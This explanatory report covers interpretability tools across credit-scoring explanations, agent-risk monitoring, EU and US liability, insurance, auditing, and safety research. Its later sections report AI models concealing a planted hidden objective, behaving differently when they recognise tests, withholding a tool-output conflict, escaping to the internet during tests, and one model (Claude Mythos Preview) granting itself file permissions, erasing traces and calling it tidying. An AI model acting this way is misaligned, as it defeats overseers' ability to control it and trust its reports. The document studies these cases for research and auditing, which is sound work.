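The most damaging result is a mathematical proof in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues. It shows that for flexible models such as neural networks, a class of attribution methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing at some of the questions people most want to answer. One is whether a small rise in a variable would raise or lower the prediction. The proof covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the reference, and linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each. SHAP's users generally count both properties as strengths.

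Two models can assign the same Shapley value to an applicant's income even if a change in income would affect her score differently under each. Suppose income is the only variable in both models. Its Shapley value is then the applicant's score minus the average score in the reference group. If both models give her 440 and both average 680, each assigns −240 to her income. Yet a small pay rise might improve her score under one model and reduce it under the other.

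Lenders can rule out some of these cases. Many build their credit models so that the score can never fall as income rises, a restriction that the theorem's flexible models lack. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and running the model repeatedly to answer it. The refused applicant probably wants to know what would have got her the loan. A few runs would show that she would have been approved with debts of $10,000 or an income of $54,000, and neither number appears among her Shapley values.

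### What research since then adds

This problem follows from a theorem, so a firm can't solve it by calculating Shapley values faster or exactly. Research in 2025 and 2026 has largely moved on to other methods and stricter standards of proof. Barez and colleagues treat the argument over attribution as part of the field's history, and note that researchers later had a similar one about attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate words to each other. They describe recent demands for reproducible and falsifiable claims, and propose a common framework for judging explanations of a model's internals.

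A refusal notice does badly by that standard, because the claim "your income was the main reason" is hard to disprove when nobody knows the reference group.

Tatsat and Shater (2025) repeat a common criticism, that attribution doesn't show how a model used its inputs. Even a perfectly faithful attribution would have this limitation, which matters more as banks start to use language models.

### From credit scores to AI agents

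Feature attribution is poorly suited to a language model that reads a whole loan file. The inputs are thousands of tokens, and removing one can reverse the meaning of the rest, as when "has not missed a payment" loses its "not". A bank could instead treat each document in the file as a single input. Six documents have only 64 possible combinations, so the calculation is manageable, but it might show only that the bank statements mattered most, without identifying what in them mattered. The method suits AI agents even less, because they take a series of actions and don't produce one score to divide among the inputs.

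For this reason, Tatsat and Shater turned to white-box tools, which *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already discussed for the financial industry. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), they monitor agents that can call outside software, for instance to look up a balance sheet or send an email. An agent's log records a mistake only after the agent has acted, and Tatsat and Shater wanted a warning beforehand.

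The analysts recorded the activations of two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, just before each step of a task. They used ready-made sparse autoencoders to convert these activations into features. One probe used the features to predict whether the step required a tool, and another to predict whether the next tool call was low, medium or high risk. The analysts also trained probes on the raw activations for comparison.

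| Accuracy on new examples | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, autoencoder features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed, raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk level, autoencoder features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk level, raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |

The feature probe was only slightly more accurate at rating risk than a monitor that always answered "low". Of the 987 GPT-OSS tool calls in its test, 876 were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time, compared with 90.3% for the probe. The probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and raised 20 false alarms of high risk. That makes it more useful than always answering "low", but a bank would not want to rely on it to stop a wrong payment.

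The probes also did poorly on an unfamiliar set of tools, where those trained on features matched the risk labels in fewer than half of cases. In one trading task, the agent placed an order, looked it up, cancelled it, checked the account and opened a support ticket, and the probe rated all five actions high-risk. The labels are crude, however, because the analysts assigned them by keywords in the tools' names. The tool-need probe generalized better. Features did slightly better than raw activations on GPT-OSS and slightly worse on Gemma, so this study only partly supports Rakuten's finding that features work better on unfamiliar data.

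In the tests on familiar tools, the raw activations outperformed the features on every measure. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this but keep the features because an investigator can look up what triggered a warning. They argue that high-stakes work in finance needs evidence for audits and for finding the root cause of a failure, as well as accurate warnings. With GPT-OSS, using the features adds about 65 errors per 1,000 decisions about whether a tool is needed, and with Gemma it adds about 96.

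An auditor may not get much in return. Gemma's top features for risk make sense, as they respond to usernames, passwords and logging in. But its top features for whether a tool is needed have labels such as "punctuation, numbers, list sequences" and "legal and formal language". An auditor would learn little from those about why the monitor expected a tool call.

The analysts tested whether the features mattered by setting some to zero. Removing the ten most important changed the GPT-OSS probe's verdict in four of ten test steps, while removing 200 changed the Gemma probe's verdict in one of ten. The test was small, and it shows only which features the monitoring probe uses to reach its verdict. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't show that the agent uses those features to decide what to do. An attribution could therefore describe the monitor accurately and still give the wrong explanation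 of the agent's behaviour.

Barclays staff did this work, but it isn't yet evidence of routine use. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, calls the bank's monitor a "research setup". The headline is also somewhat exaggerated, because the study's risk probe estimates how serious an ordinary action would be, not whether the agent has bad intentions.

### Standard practice without proof of accuracy

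Feature attribution has become standard practice in British finance, although no one has shown that its explanations are generally faithful. Firms probably adopted it because it suits the documents they have to produce. A notice needs a few reasons in order of importance, and a model file needs a page on how the model works. SHAP assigns every variable a number, and the numbers sum to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline. Firms can then reuse the same template for the next model.

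Nobody involved has much incentive to check whether the stated reasons for a loan decision are right. A customer whose card is blocked by a false fraud alarm calls to complain, but an applicant given a misleading reason has nothing to compare it with. A supervisor who reviews the file can see that the bank followed a recognised method. Most of the harm falls on the applicant. If the lender tells her that income was her main problem, she may spend years trying to earn another $24,000 when paying off $8,000 of debt would have been enough.

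The tool still has some value, even to her, because both of the factors it listed did lower her score. Validators also find real errors with it. But it isn't indispensable, since a lender could still send its notices using counterfactuals or a scorecard. Its popularity is weak evidence of its accuracy, and white-box tools could also become popular whether or not they are accurate. The Barclays analysts already prefer a less accurate monitor because its output is better suited to an audit. They may be right if the features help investigators find the causes of failures, but they haven't tested that.

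Supervisors could set a harder test for attribution by asking lenders to check their stated reasons against the model. The lender would move only the named factor to its reference value, then do the same for each other factor and compare how much the score improved. For the refused applicant, that would take two extra runs of the model.

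## Liability, insurance and assurance to customers

In a lawsuit, unlike a loan refusal, the other side has good reason to check a company's explanation and can hire an expert to attack it. Liability is therefore a harder test for interpretability tools than compliance has been, and a company that passed it could save a lot of money. So far, courts, insurers and customers have mostly relied on other kinds of evidence.

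### What a defendant has to show

Someone harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence, but must prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Public authorities can also sue a company for misleading people about risks it knew of. A defendant will therefore try to show that its system didn't cause the harm, that it took reasonable care, or that it knew of no defect.

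Causation requires that a fault produced the output and that the output led to the injury. White-box evidence bears only on the first. If engineers suppress a suspected feature and the dangerous answer stops appearing, they have some evidence that the feature caused it. But the dispute is often about whether the output led to the injury. Platformer's report *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that OpenAI will argue that the people harmed were in crisis long before they opened ChatGPT, a claim that the model's activations could not confirm or refute.

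To prove reasonable care, a company needs records of its tests, monitors and response to complaints. A scan of the model's internals before release could be part of that record. It would be weaker evidence that the company knew of no defect, because lawyers establish what a company knew mainly from its emails and test reports.

American civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not. A white-box tool that is right four times in five might therefore help to win a lawsuit, even though it would be useless for certifying that a potentially dangerous model is safe.

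### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by a defect even if they took every care, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The rules cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and the rules don't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan.

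A product's opacity does not excuse its manufacturer from liability. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory text that the Council of the European Union published with the articles, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile that evidence into a new document that a layperson can follow. If it fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it did not meet a mandatory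 safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. According to the recitals, a product fails to meet such a requirement if it lacks the means to keep logs the law requires.

The presumption that matters most for interpretability applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to "explain the inner workings of an AI system". The company can rebut the presumption, but in effect the company that built an opaque model now has to explain it. A tool that could trace the cause of an answer might then be worth as much to the company as the amount claimed.

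This is the best legal argument for white-box tools, but no court has tested it. A company might rebut the presumption without them by rerunning the conversation or showing that the injury had another cause.

It is also unclear how much information about a model's internals a company must disclose. Probe scores already in the company's logs are clearly at its disposal. The recitals refer to "compiling or classifying the available evidence", which suggests that courts can't order new experiments on the model's activations. A claimant's expert might instead ask for access to the model, and the court would have to weigh that request against the company's interest in protecting its trade secrets.

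Better interpretability tools will weaken one defence against liability, which applies if a manufacturer proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant time includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, and a developer that hosts and updates its own chatbot arguably never gives up control. The test is objective, so each improvement in interpretability narrows the defence even for developers that never use the tools.

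A firm that puts its own name on a chatbot built with a rented model counts as a manufacturer too, and may have to pay for the model's defects. The developer can try to show that the fault lay in the finished product's design. White-box evidence might help to divide the blame, but only the developer can produce it. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), advises companies to check whether their supplier contracts give them the information they would need to defend a claim.

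Countries have been slow to adopt the directive. Reed Smith found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 countries had drafts, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the law takes effect on 9 December and expressly covers AI systems, but that its practical effects won't be clear until the first judgments. Where a country is late, claimants will mostly have to rely on its older law, because a directive doesn't by itself bind private companies.

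The national laws will also differ. Finland won't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, so a developer sued there would gain nothing by proving that existing tools could not have found it. Finland and Sweden propose a test that is easier to meet than "excessive difficulties", and their test may conflict with the directive.

The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want them back, while the centre-right thinks the AI Act is enough. Part of the dispute, which *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) explored in interviews, concerns harm that a system causes during testing, before anyone sells it. The product directive probably doesn't cover such harm, even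 though testing is when a developer understands a model least and has the most reason to examine its internals.

### The American suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and in some cases encourages people to harm themselves or others. The suits don't amount to eight separate investigations, because they share the same lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

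The states' cases against OpenAI are mainly about consumer protection. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks adequately. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan adds that they accuse OpenAI of speeding up safety testing while it marketed the product as safe. The states therefore need to prove what the company knew and what it told the public, but not how the model works.

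Their template is New Mexico's case against Meta. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public that its platforms were safe for children, which the state argued Meta knew was false. A judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. Meta has also agreed to a settlement worth up to $18 billion over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Sums this large give AI companies good reason to take such cases seriously.

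Florida had sued OpenAI in June on broader grounds, including negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land. Its attorney general alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) is based on personal knowledge only for OpenAI's public statements and on "information and belief" for everything else, so Florida had evidently not yet proved what happened inside the company. Later that month, state attorneys general were demanding internal documents from OpenAI (Miller, 2026, *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*).

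One of the states' requests, if granted, could create demand for interpretability. They want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. A judge would then have to decide what counts as proof that they do, and Nanda doubts that any existing method could provide it.

No reported judgment in an AI case appears to have depended on evidence from a model's activations. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares, and the customer needed little more than a screenshot as evidence. The closest case is probably a Miami jury's August 2025 verdict ordering Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. The claimants' expert had recovered data from the car's computer that Tesla said it could not find, including what the system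 had detected before the crash. But the data was a log of the software's behaviour, and nobody had to interpret the neural network behind it.

### A logged warning, argued from both sides

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers health questions. A probe scores each answer from 0 to 1 for dangerous advice, and the system blocks any answer that scores above 0.9. A user asks whether she can take two medicines together. The chatbot says she can, the probe scores the answer 0.73, and the system sends it and logs the score. She ends up in hospital and sues the company.

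Her lawyer would say that the company's own instrument detected the danger and the company sent the answer anyway. A juror may well take 0.73 to mean a 73% chance of harm. The company's expert would reply with figures on what the probe does at different thresholds. Suppose the chatbot gives a million answers a day, of which 200 are dangerous:

| Threshold | Dangerous answers blocked | Harmless answers blocked |
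|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 2,000 |
| 0.7 | 160 | 20,000 |

Only 40 of the 18,040 answers between the two thresholds are dangerous, or about 0.2%, so the warning was much weaker than it sounds. If the company had blocked every answer in that range, it would have refused 450 harmless answers for each dangerous one it stopped.

The lawyer can fairly reply that the company could have sent those answers to a second model to check, as Anthropic does with exchanges its probe flags. One American test for negligence, which the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. At one cent per answer, the extra check would cost about $180 a day. If one dangerous answer in 1,000 led to an injury costing $50,000, and the check caught all 40 dangerous answers each day, it would prevent an average of $2,000 of harm daily. Because that is more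 than the check would cost, the company was negligent on those figures.

If the company had kept no scores, the claimant would have found this argument much harder to make. But the company would also have lost its best defence, that it measured the trade-off before choosing the threshold.

A low score would have helped the company more in an American negligence case than under the European directive. If the probe had given the answer a score of 0.02, the company could tell a jury that its monitor gave no sign of a problem. Under the directive, the product could still be defective, and the log would show that the safeguard had missed the danger.

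The lawyers could have nearly the same argument about a black-box monitor. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, they alleged that the company's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. That system works from text. A court would probably care more that a warning existed, and what the company did about it, than whether the warning came from the model's activations.

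### Whether it pays not to look

A company that finds a harmful feature in its model and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself, so its lawyers might reasonably question why it looked for one. The problem is worse for interpretability than for most safety tests because, as Basu and colleagues found, a probe may detect a hazard that steering can't reliably fix. The company would then have to delay the release, add another safeguard, or release the model with a documented hazard.

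Companies can try to keep such findings confidential by running the investigation through their lawyers. This works less well in Europe because many countries there, Reed Smith warns, don't protect communications with in-house lawyers.

In Europe, a manufacturer's liability doesn't depend on what it knew, and the company can't claim that a defect was undiscoverable merely because it never looked. A developer that avoids interpretability tools is still liable for the harm its product causes, and it loses the chance to prevent that harm.

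The incentive not to look is stronger in the United States, where a company that knew about a danger can face a claim of deception or punitive damages after an accident. But negligence law also covers dangers that a careful company should have known about. In a 1932 case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radio to pick up weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court still held the owner liable because the sets were cheap and reliable. A lawyer could argue the same about a developer that didn't use a probe that costs almost nothing to run. That argument would be much harder to make about a sparse autoencoder, which is neither cheap nor especially reliable.

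These arguments all rest on older law. No court has yet held a developer liable for failing to examine its model's internals, or punished one for what it found there. Until one does, a cautious company will probably prefer looking for faults it can fix before release to running a general search that might reveal dangers it can't remove.

### What insurers ask for

Some insurers are refusing to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product, cyber and technology policies for such gaps before the European rules apply.

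One underwriter told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the output of language models was "too much of a black box", which suggests demand for interpretability. Insurers worry more, though, that thousands of customers may use the same model and suffer from the same fault.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in a year. Its expected cost is $10 million a year, whether or not the faults are independent. If they are, it will pay close to that amount each year. If they all come from one shared model, it will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. A white-box tool that halved the chance of the shared fault would cut the expected cost to $5 million, but the insurer could still lose $1 billion. Capping payouts or limiting the number of customers who use the same model would protect it more.

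Other insurers do sell cover for AI based on its performance. Munich Re has offered such guarantees since 2018. Armilla, which arranges cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market, assesses a model beforehand and compensates the customer if the model later performs much worse. Both parties can measure the drop from the model's outputs, so they don't have to agree on its cause.

An insurer could offer a discount for white-box monitoring, but the discount might be too small to matter. A firm that pays $50,000 a year for cover and persuades its insurer that a monitor prevents a fifth of its expected claims would save at most about $10,000 a year, which would pay for very little of an interpretability engineer's time.

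### Certificates and questionnaires

Customers who want assurance about an AI product often ask for a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To pass, a company needs policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, and records, including event logs. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own procedures. An annex lists explainability as one of several objectives that an organisation may want to consider.

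AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, involves more testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that combines certification with insurance, launched it in 2025. The standard requires outside testers to attack the agent regularly and look for harmful answers, invented facts and data leaks. The startup has a financial interest in predicting which agents will cause claims, so its choice of evidence is informative. It chose adversarial tests, logs and written policies, all of which a certifier can check without the model's activations.

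The Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire for AI suppliers covers explainability, but it lets the supplier decide how much its service needs and how to evaluate it, so a feature attribution report would presumably be enough. A July 2025 US executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy lets vendors meet its transparency requirement with system prompts, specifications and evaluations, and tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

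None of these standards or questionnaires requires white-box evidence, for sensible reasons. A buyer choosing among five chatbots can give them all the same test but can't easily compare the models' internal features. Four of the five vendors may also rent their models and have no internals to show. White-box evidence would become useful to a buyer who had been harmed by a fault that every test missed, but that buyer might simply ask for better tests.

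### Whether an outside auditor could repeat a finding

If a court or insurer did ask for evidence from inside a model, somebody outside the company would have to check it. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field isn't ready for this. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare directly. The networks were small and had learned a well-understood piece of mathematics. In a lawsuit, experts would be arguing about a far larger network, and each side would pay its own experts.

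Small choices of method can change the result. Take activation patching, a common way to find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. Researchers run the model on a prompt that produces the behaviour and on an altered prompt that doesn't. They copy one component's activations from the original run into the altered one, and calculate how much of the behaviour returns:

$$\Delta_k = F(\text{altered run with component } k \text{ copied in}) - F(\text{altered run})$$

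*F* is the chosen measure of the behaviour. Suppose someone uses two pairs of prompts to find out which of two components makes a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose. They can measure the probability of the dangerous answer or its log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the answer appears to the probability that it doesn't.

| | Probability, first pair | Probability, second pair | Average gain in probability | Average gain in log-odds |
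|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 50% → 70% | 1% → 1% | 10 points | 0.42 |
| Component B | 50% → 50% | 1% → 5% | 2 points | 0.83 |

Component A looks five times as important as B when measured by probability, but half as important when measured by log-odds. Both measures are legitimate, so opposing experts could each blame a different part of the model without making a mistake. Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of altered prompt can also change the result, as can any change that pushes the model into a state it would never normally reach.

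Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticism, and turn what they learn into guidelines for auditors. The early examples are sound but basic, such as testing an explanation on randomly chosen data, running the method on a scrambled model to see whether it still "finds" something, and confirming a correlation by intervening. They also want software that traces each claim to the assumptions it depends on.

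This is a position paper, and several of its authors work for Martian, an AI company. They haven't yet recruited users for the platform, and they say nobody should rely on the guidelines until people have tested them in practice. They also concede that checking the largest models may take too much computing. So auditors have no accepted procedure to follow today.

Guidelines might not be enough. Lan and colleagues cite work suggesting that several different circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well. If so, two experts could follow the guidelines and still disagree about the mechanism. This would be a problem in an American federal court, where the judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Judges may consider whether others can test the method, how often it is wrong, whether standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. A circuit-tracing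 graph would be hard to defend on most of these points.

A company can avoid much of the difficulty by claiming less. "This circuit caused the answer" is hard to verify, but any expert with access to the model can check that "suppressing this feature stopped the dangerous answer in 92 of 100 reruns", or recompute a probe's score for a particular conversation. The company would have to keep the exact version of the model, the probe and the full input. Many developers replace their models several times a year, so a company worried about liability claims should probably start by keeping those copies, which would be just as useful for a black-box rerun.

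## Whether commercial use makes AI safer

Safety researchers most fear failures that no customer would report, such as a model that behaves well only while being tested. Firms buy interpretability tools to deal with other problems, but their spending could still help with these failures if it paid for safety researchers, produced software that safety teams can reuse, gave people practice on real models, or gave outside auditors access to those models.

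### What sales have done for safety so far

Commercial money already pays for some safety research. Goodfire's September 2026 study of models that cheat on their tasks has 18 authors, and the company published the findings for anyone to use. But Silico earns little, so this money comes mostly from investors who hope for customers later. Experienced staff are also scarce. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it would have regained Cammarata without making the field any larger. High pay will probably attract newcomers eventually.

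Shared infrastructure has a better record. A developer that already reads activations to catch misuse can add a probe for deception at little extra cost, and OpenAI uses activation probes to monitor its own agents. Companies can also use tools that come from safety research. The natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in sentences, began with a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and no customer paid for its invention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) came with training code and ready-made versions for popular open-weight models, so any firm that runs one of those models can now use the tool.

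Practice on real models improves safety if skill at finding everyday faults also helps researchers find hidden ones. Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 gives some evidence that it does. Researchers used the same tool to explain why the model answered English speakers in Russian and to look for signs that it recognised safety tests.

Commercial use has helped outside auditors least. In 2026, Claude models reached the open internet by mistake during cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic then agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. An accident prompted the investigation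 rather than a customer's request, and neither transcripts nor interviews show a model's activations.

### A hidden objective and four teams

The closest thing to a fair test of a safety tool is to try it on a model with a planted fault, because the people who planted the fault know the right answer. Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, which Amodei cited in his essay. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it expected a reward model to score highly. A reward model is used in training from human feedback to predict which answers people will prefer.

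To plant the fault, the researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that reported finding 52 biases in all reward models. Some biases were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

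Four teams who didn't know the objective searched for it, and three found it. The fourth could only talk to the model and had neither the weights nor the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed. The training data was probably more important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in this earlier work depended crucially on access to that data, which an auditor can search like any other collection of text.

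In a later study, Bricken and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents. An agent with a sparse autoencoder succeeded if the autoencoder was trained on the documents used to plant the fault, and failed if it was trained on other text. The tool may therefore have worked as an indirect way to search for those documents. If so, it would be much less useful to an outside auditor, who rarely has a developer's training data.

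### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder compresses activations into words, where a sparse autoencoder compresses them into a list of features. It consists of two language models, which begin as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives the activations *h* for a single token and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations from it. Training makes the error as small as possible:

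$$L=\lVert h-R(z)\rVert_2^2,\qquad z=V(h)$$

*V* is the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the real activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement and gets a higher reward when its descriptions allow a better reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction explains. Suppose guessing the average activations every time gives an error of 0.5, and the reconstructor's error is 0.15. The share is then 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. The versions for Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

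The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 of pieces of text, and this training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They later tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

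Readable descriptions can still be wrong. The verbalizer described a passage about Korean historical records by naming a source that the passage didn't contain. The researchers found that claims about themes were more often right than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. They use the descriptions to suggest explanations, which they then test by other means.

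The tool is too expensive for routine monitoring. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript requires generating about 5 million tokens, which is roughly the practical limit, and an agent's transcript can run to millions of tokens. Training is more affordable, at least for a model of moderate size. The reinforcement stage for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 processors, or 576 processor-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at $3 per processor-hour.

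### Agents with and without the tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the hidden-objective task with an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained their autoencoders on general text that excluded the invented documents, and varied what else the agent could use. An agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding a natural language autoencoder | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
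|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Agents succeeded more often | No reliable gain |
| Only the early text, including the invented documents | None, because searching was enough | No reliable gain |

In a typical success without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and had the autoencoder describe the activations. Some descriptions referred to the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. This is stronger evidence for white-box tools than the 2025 exercise, because the agent had no documents to find.

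The agents that could search only the early text did better than those with all the data. Agents with all the data expected the fault to come from the later stages of training and mostly looked there, while those with only the early text searched for something like "reward model" and found the fake Oxford study almost at once. A developer, who has all the data, could sometimes gain more by searching it more cleverly than by buying a tool.

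The successful agents also had help that a real auditor might lack. Earlier research had found where in this model the concept of reward-model bias was easiest to detect, and the researchers trained their autoencoder at that layer, just before the midpoint. Autoencoders from a later layer, two thirds of the way through, revealed particular biases but never the concept that linked them. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and training autoencoders at several layers would multiply the cost.

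The tool mainly helped agents see what the model's odd habits had in common, and it didn't help them find many more of those habits. The definition of success also favored the tool, because the researchers had added a grading rule so that evidence from inside the model would count.

Results were less favourable in the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues that Barez and colleagues cite, where tools that read activations gave AI agents no clear benefit. The tools included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente's team found that rewording the question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10% either way. A description given without a question has no such cue, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results. The tasks also differed, so nobody can yet say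 that one kind of tool helps and the other doesn't.

### Faults nobody planted

A tool might do well on planted faults because the training that creates them leaves unusually clear traces. Accidental faults are a more realistic test, but their causes aren't known in advance, so researchers need another way to check an explanation.

The Russian replies came from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply began, although the prompt was in English. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian started before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. They saw the same pattern in replies that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

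The researchers suspected that somebody had translated prompts into English for training and left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The descriptions had led them to the cause, whereas the Qwen Team's feature for Chinese had shown only that the model was about to write Chinese. A script comparing the language of each prompt and its reply would have found the bad examples faster, but somebody would have had to think of writing it.

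In another case the model asked a software tool to do some arithmetic. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which looks like dishonesty about the tool's output. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and gone back to its own answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Circuit tracing supported the claim that the model had precomputed the answer, but it couldn't settle whether the model had intended to deceive, which matters more for safety.

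Whether a model recognizes a test is even harder to verify, because nobody can observe what a model believes. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had the autoencoder describe the activations at each token. They counted a response as showing test awareness if any description referred to a test. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

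The researchers checked the measure by trying to change how strongly the model suspected it was being tested. They rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic, and they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. The measured awareness generally moved as expected, though some changes were too small to be sure of. The measure is therefore a reasonable way to compare two tests, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test a fifth of the time.

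This kind of information can change what a developer concludes from its own safety tests. Anthropic had already found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehavior in testing, did misbehave when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites two further details from Anthropic's report on the model. Steering in random directions had no such effect, so the result was probably not a side effect of disturbing the model. Even the worst steered version misbehaved no more often than the previous model, which did so about 11% of the time. The original test result was therefore misleading, but the new model had not become more dangerous than the old one.

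In a more worrying case, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, inserted code to give itself permission to edit a file it wasn't supposed to touch, then removed the traces and commented that it was just tidying up. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time, and that the verbalizer described the act as a cleanup to avoid detection. Anthropic said such behaviour was extremely rare. An alert reader would have seen from the code alone that something was wrong, but the activations made an innocent explanation much less likely.

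### Probes for cheating

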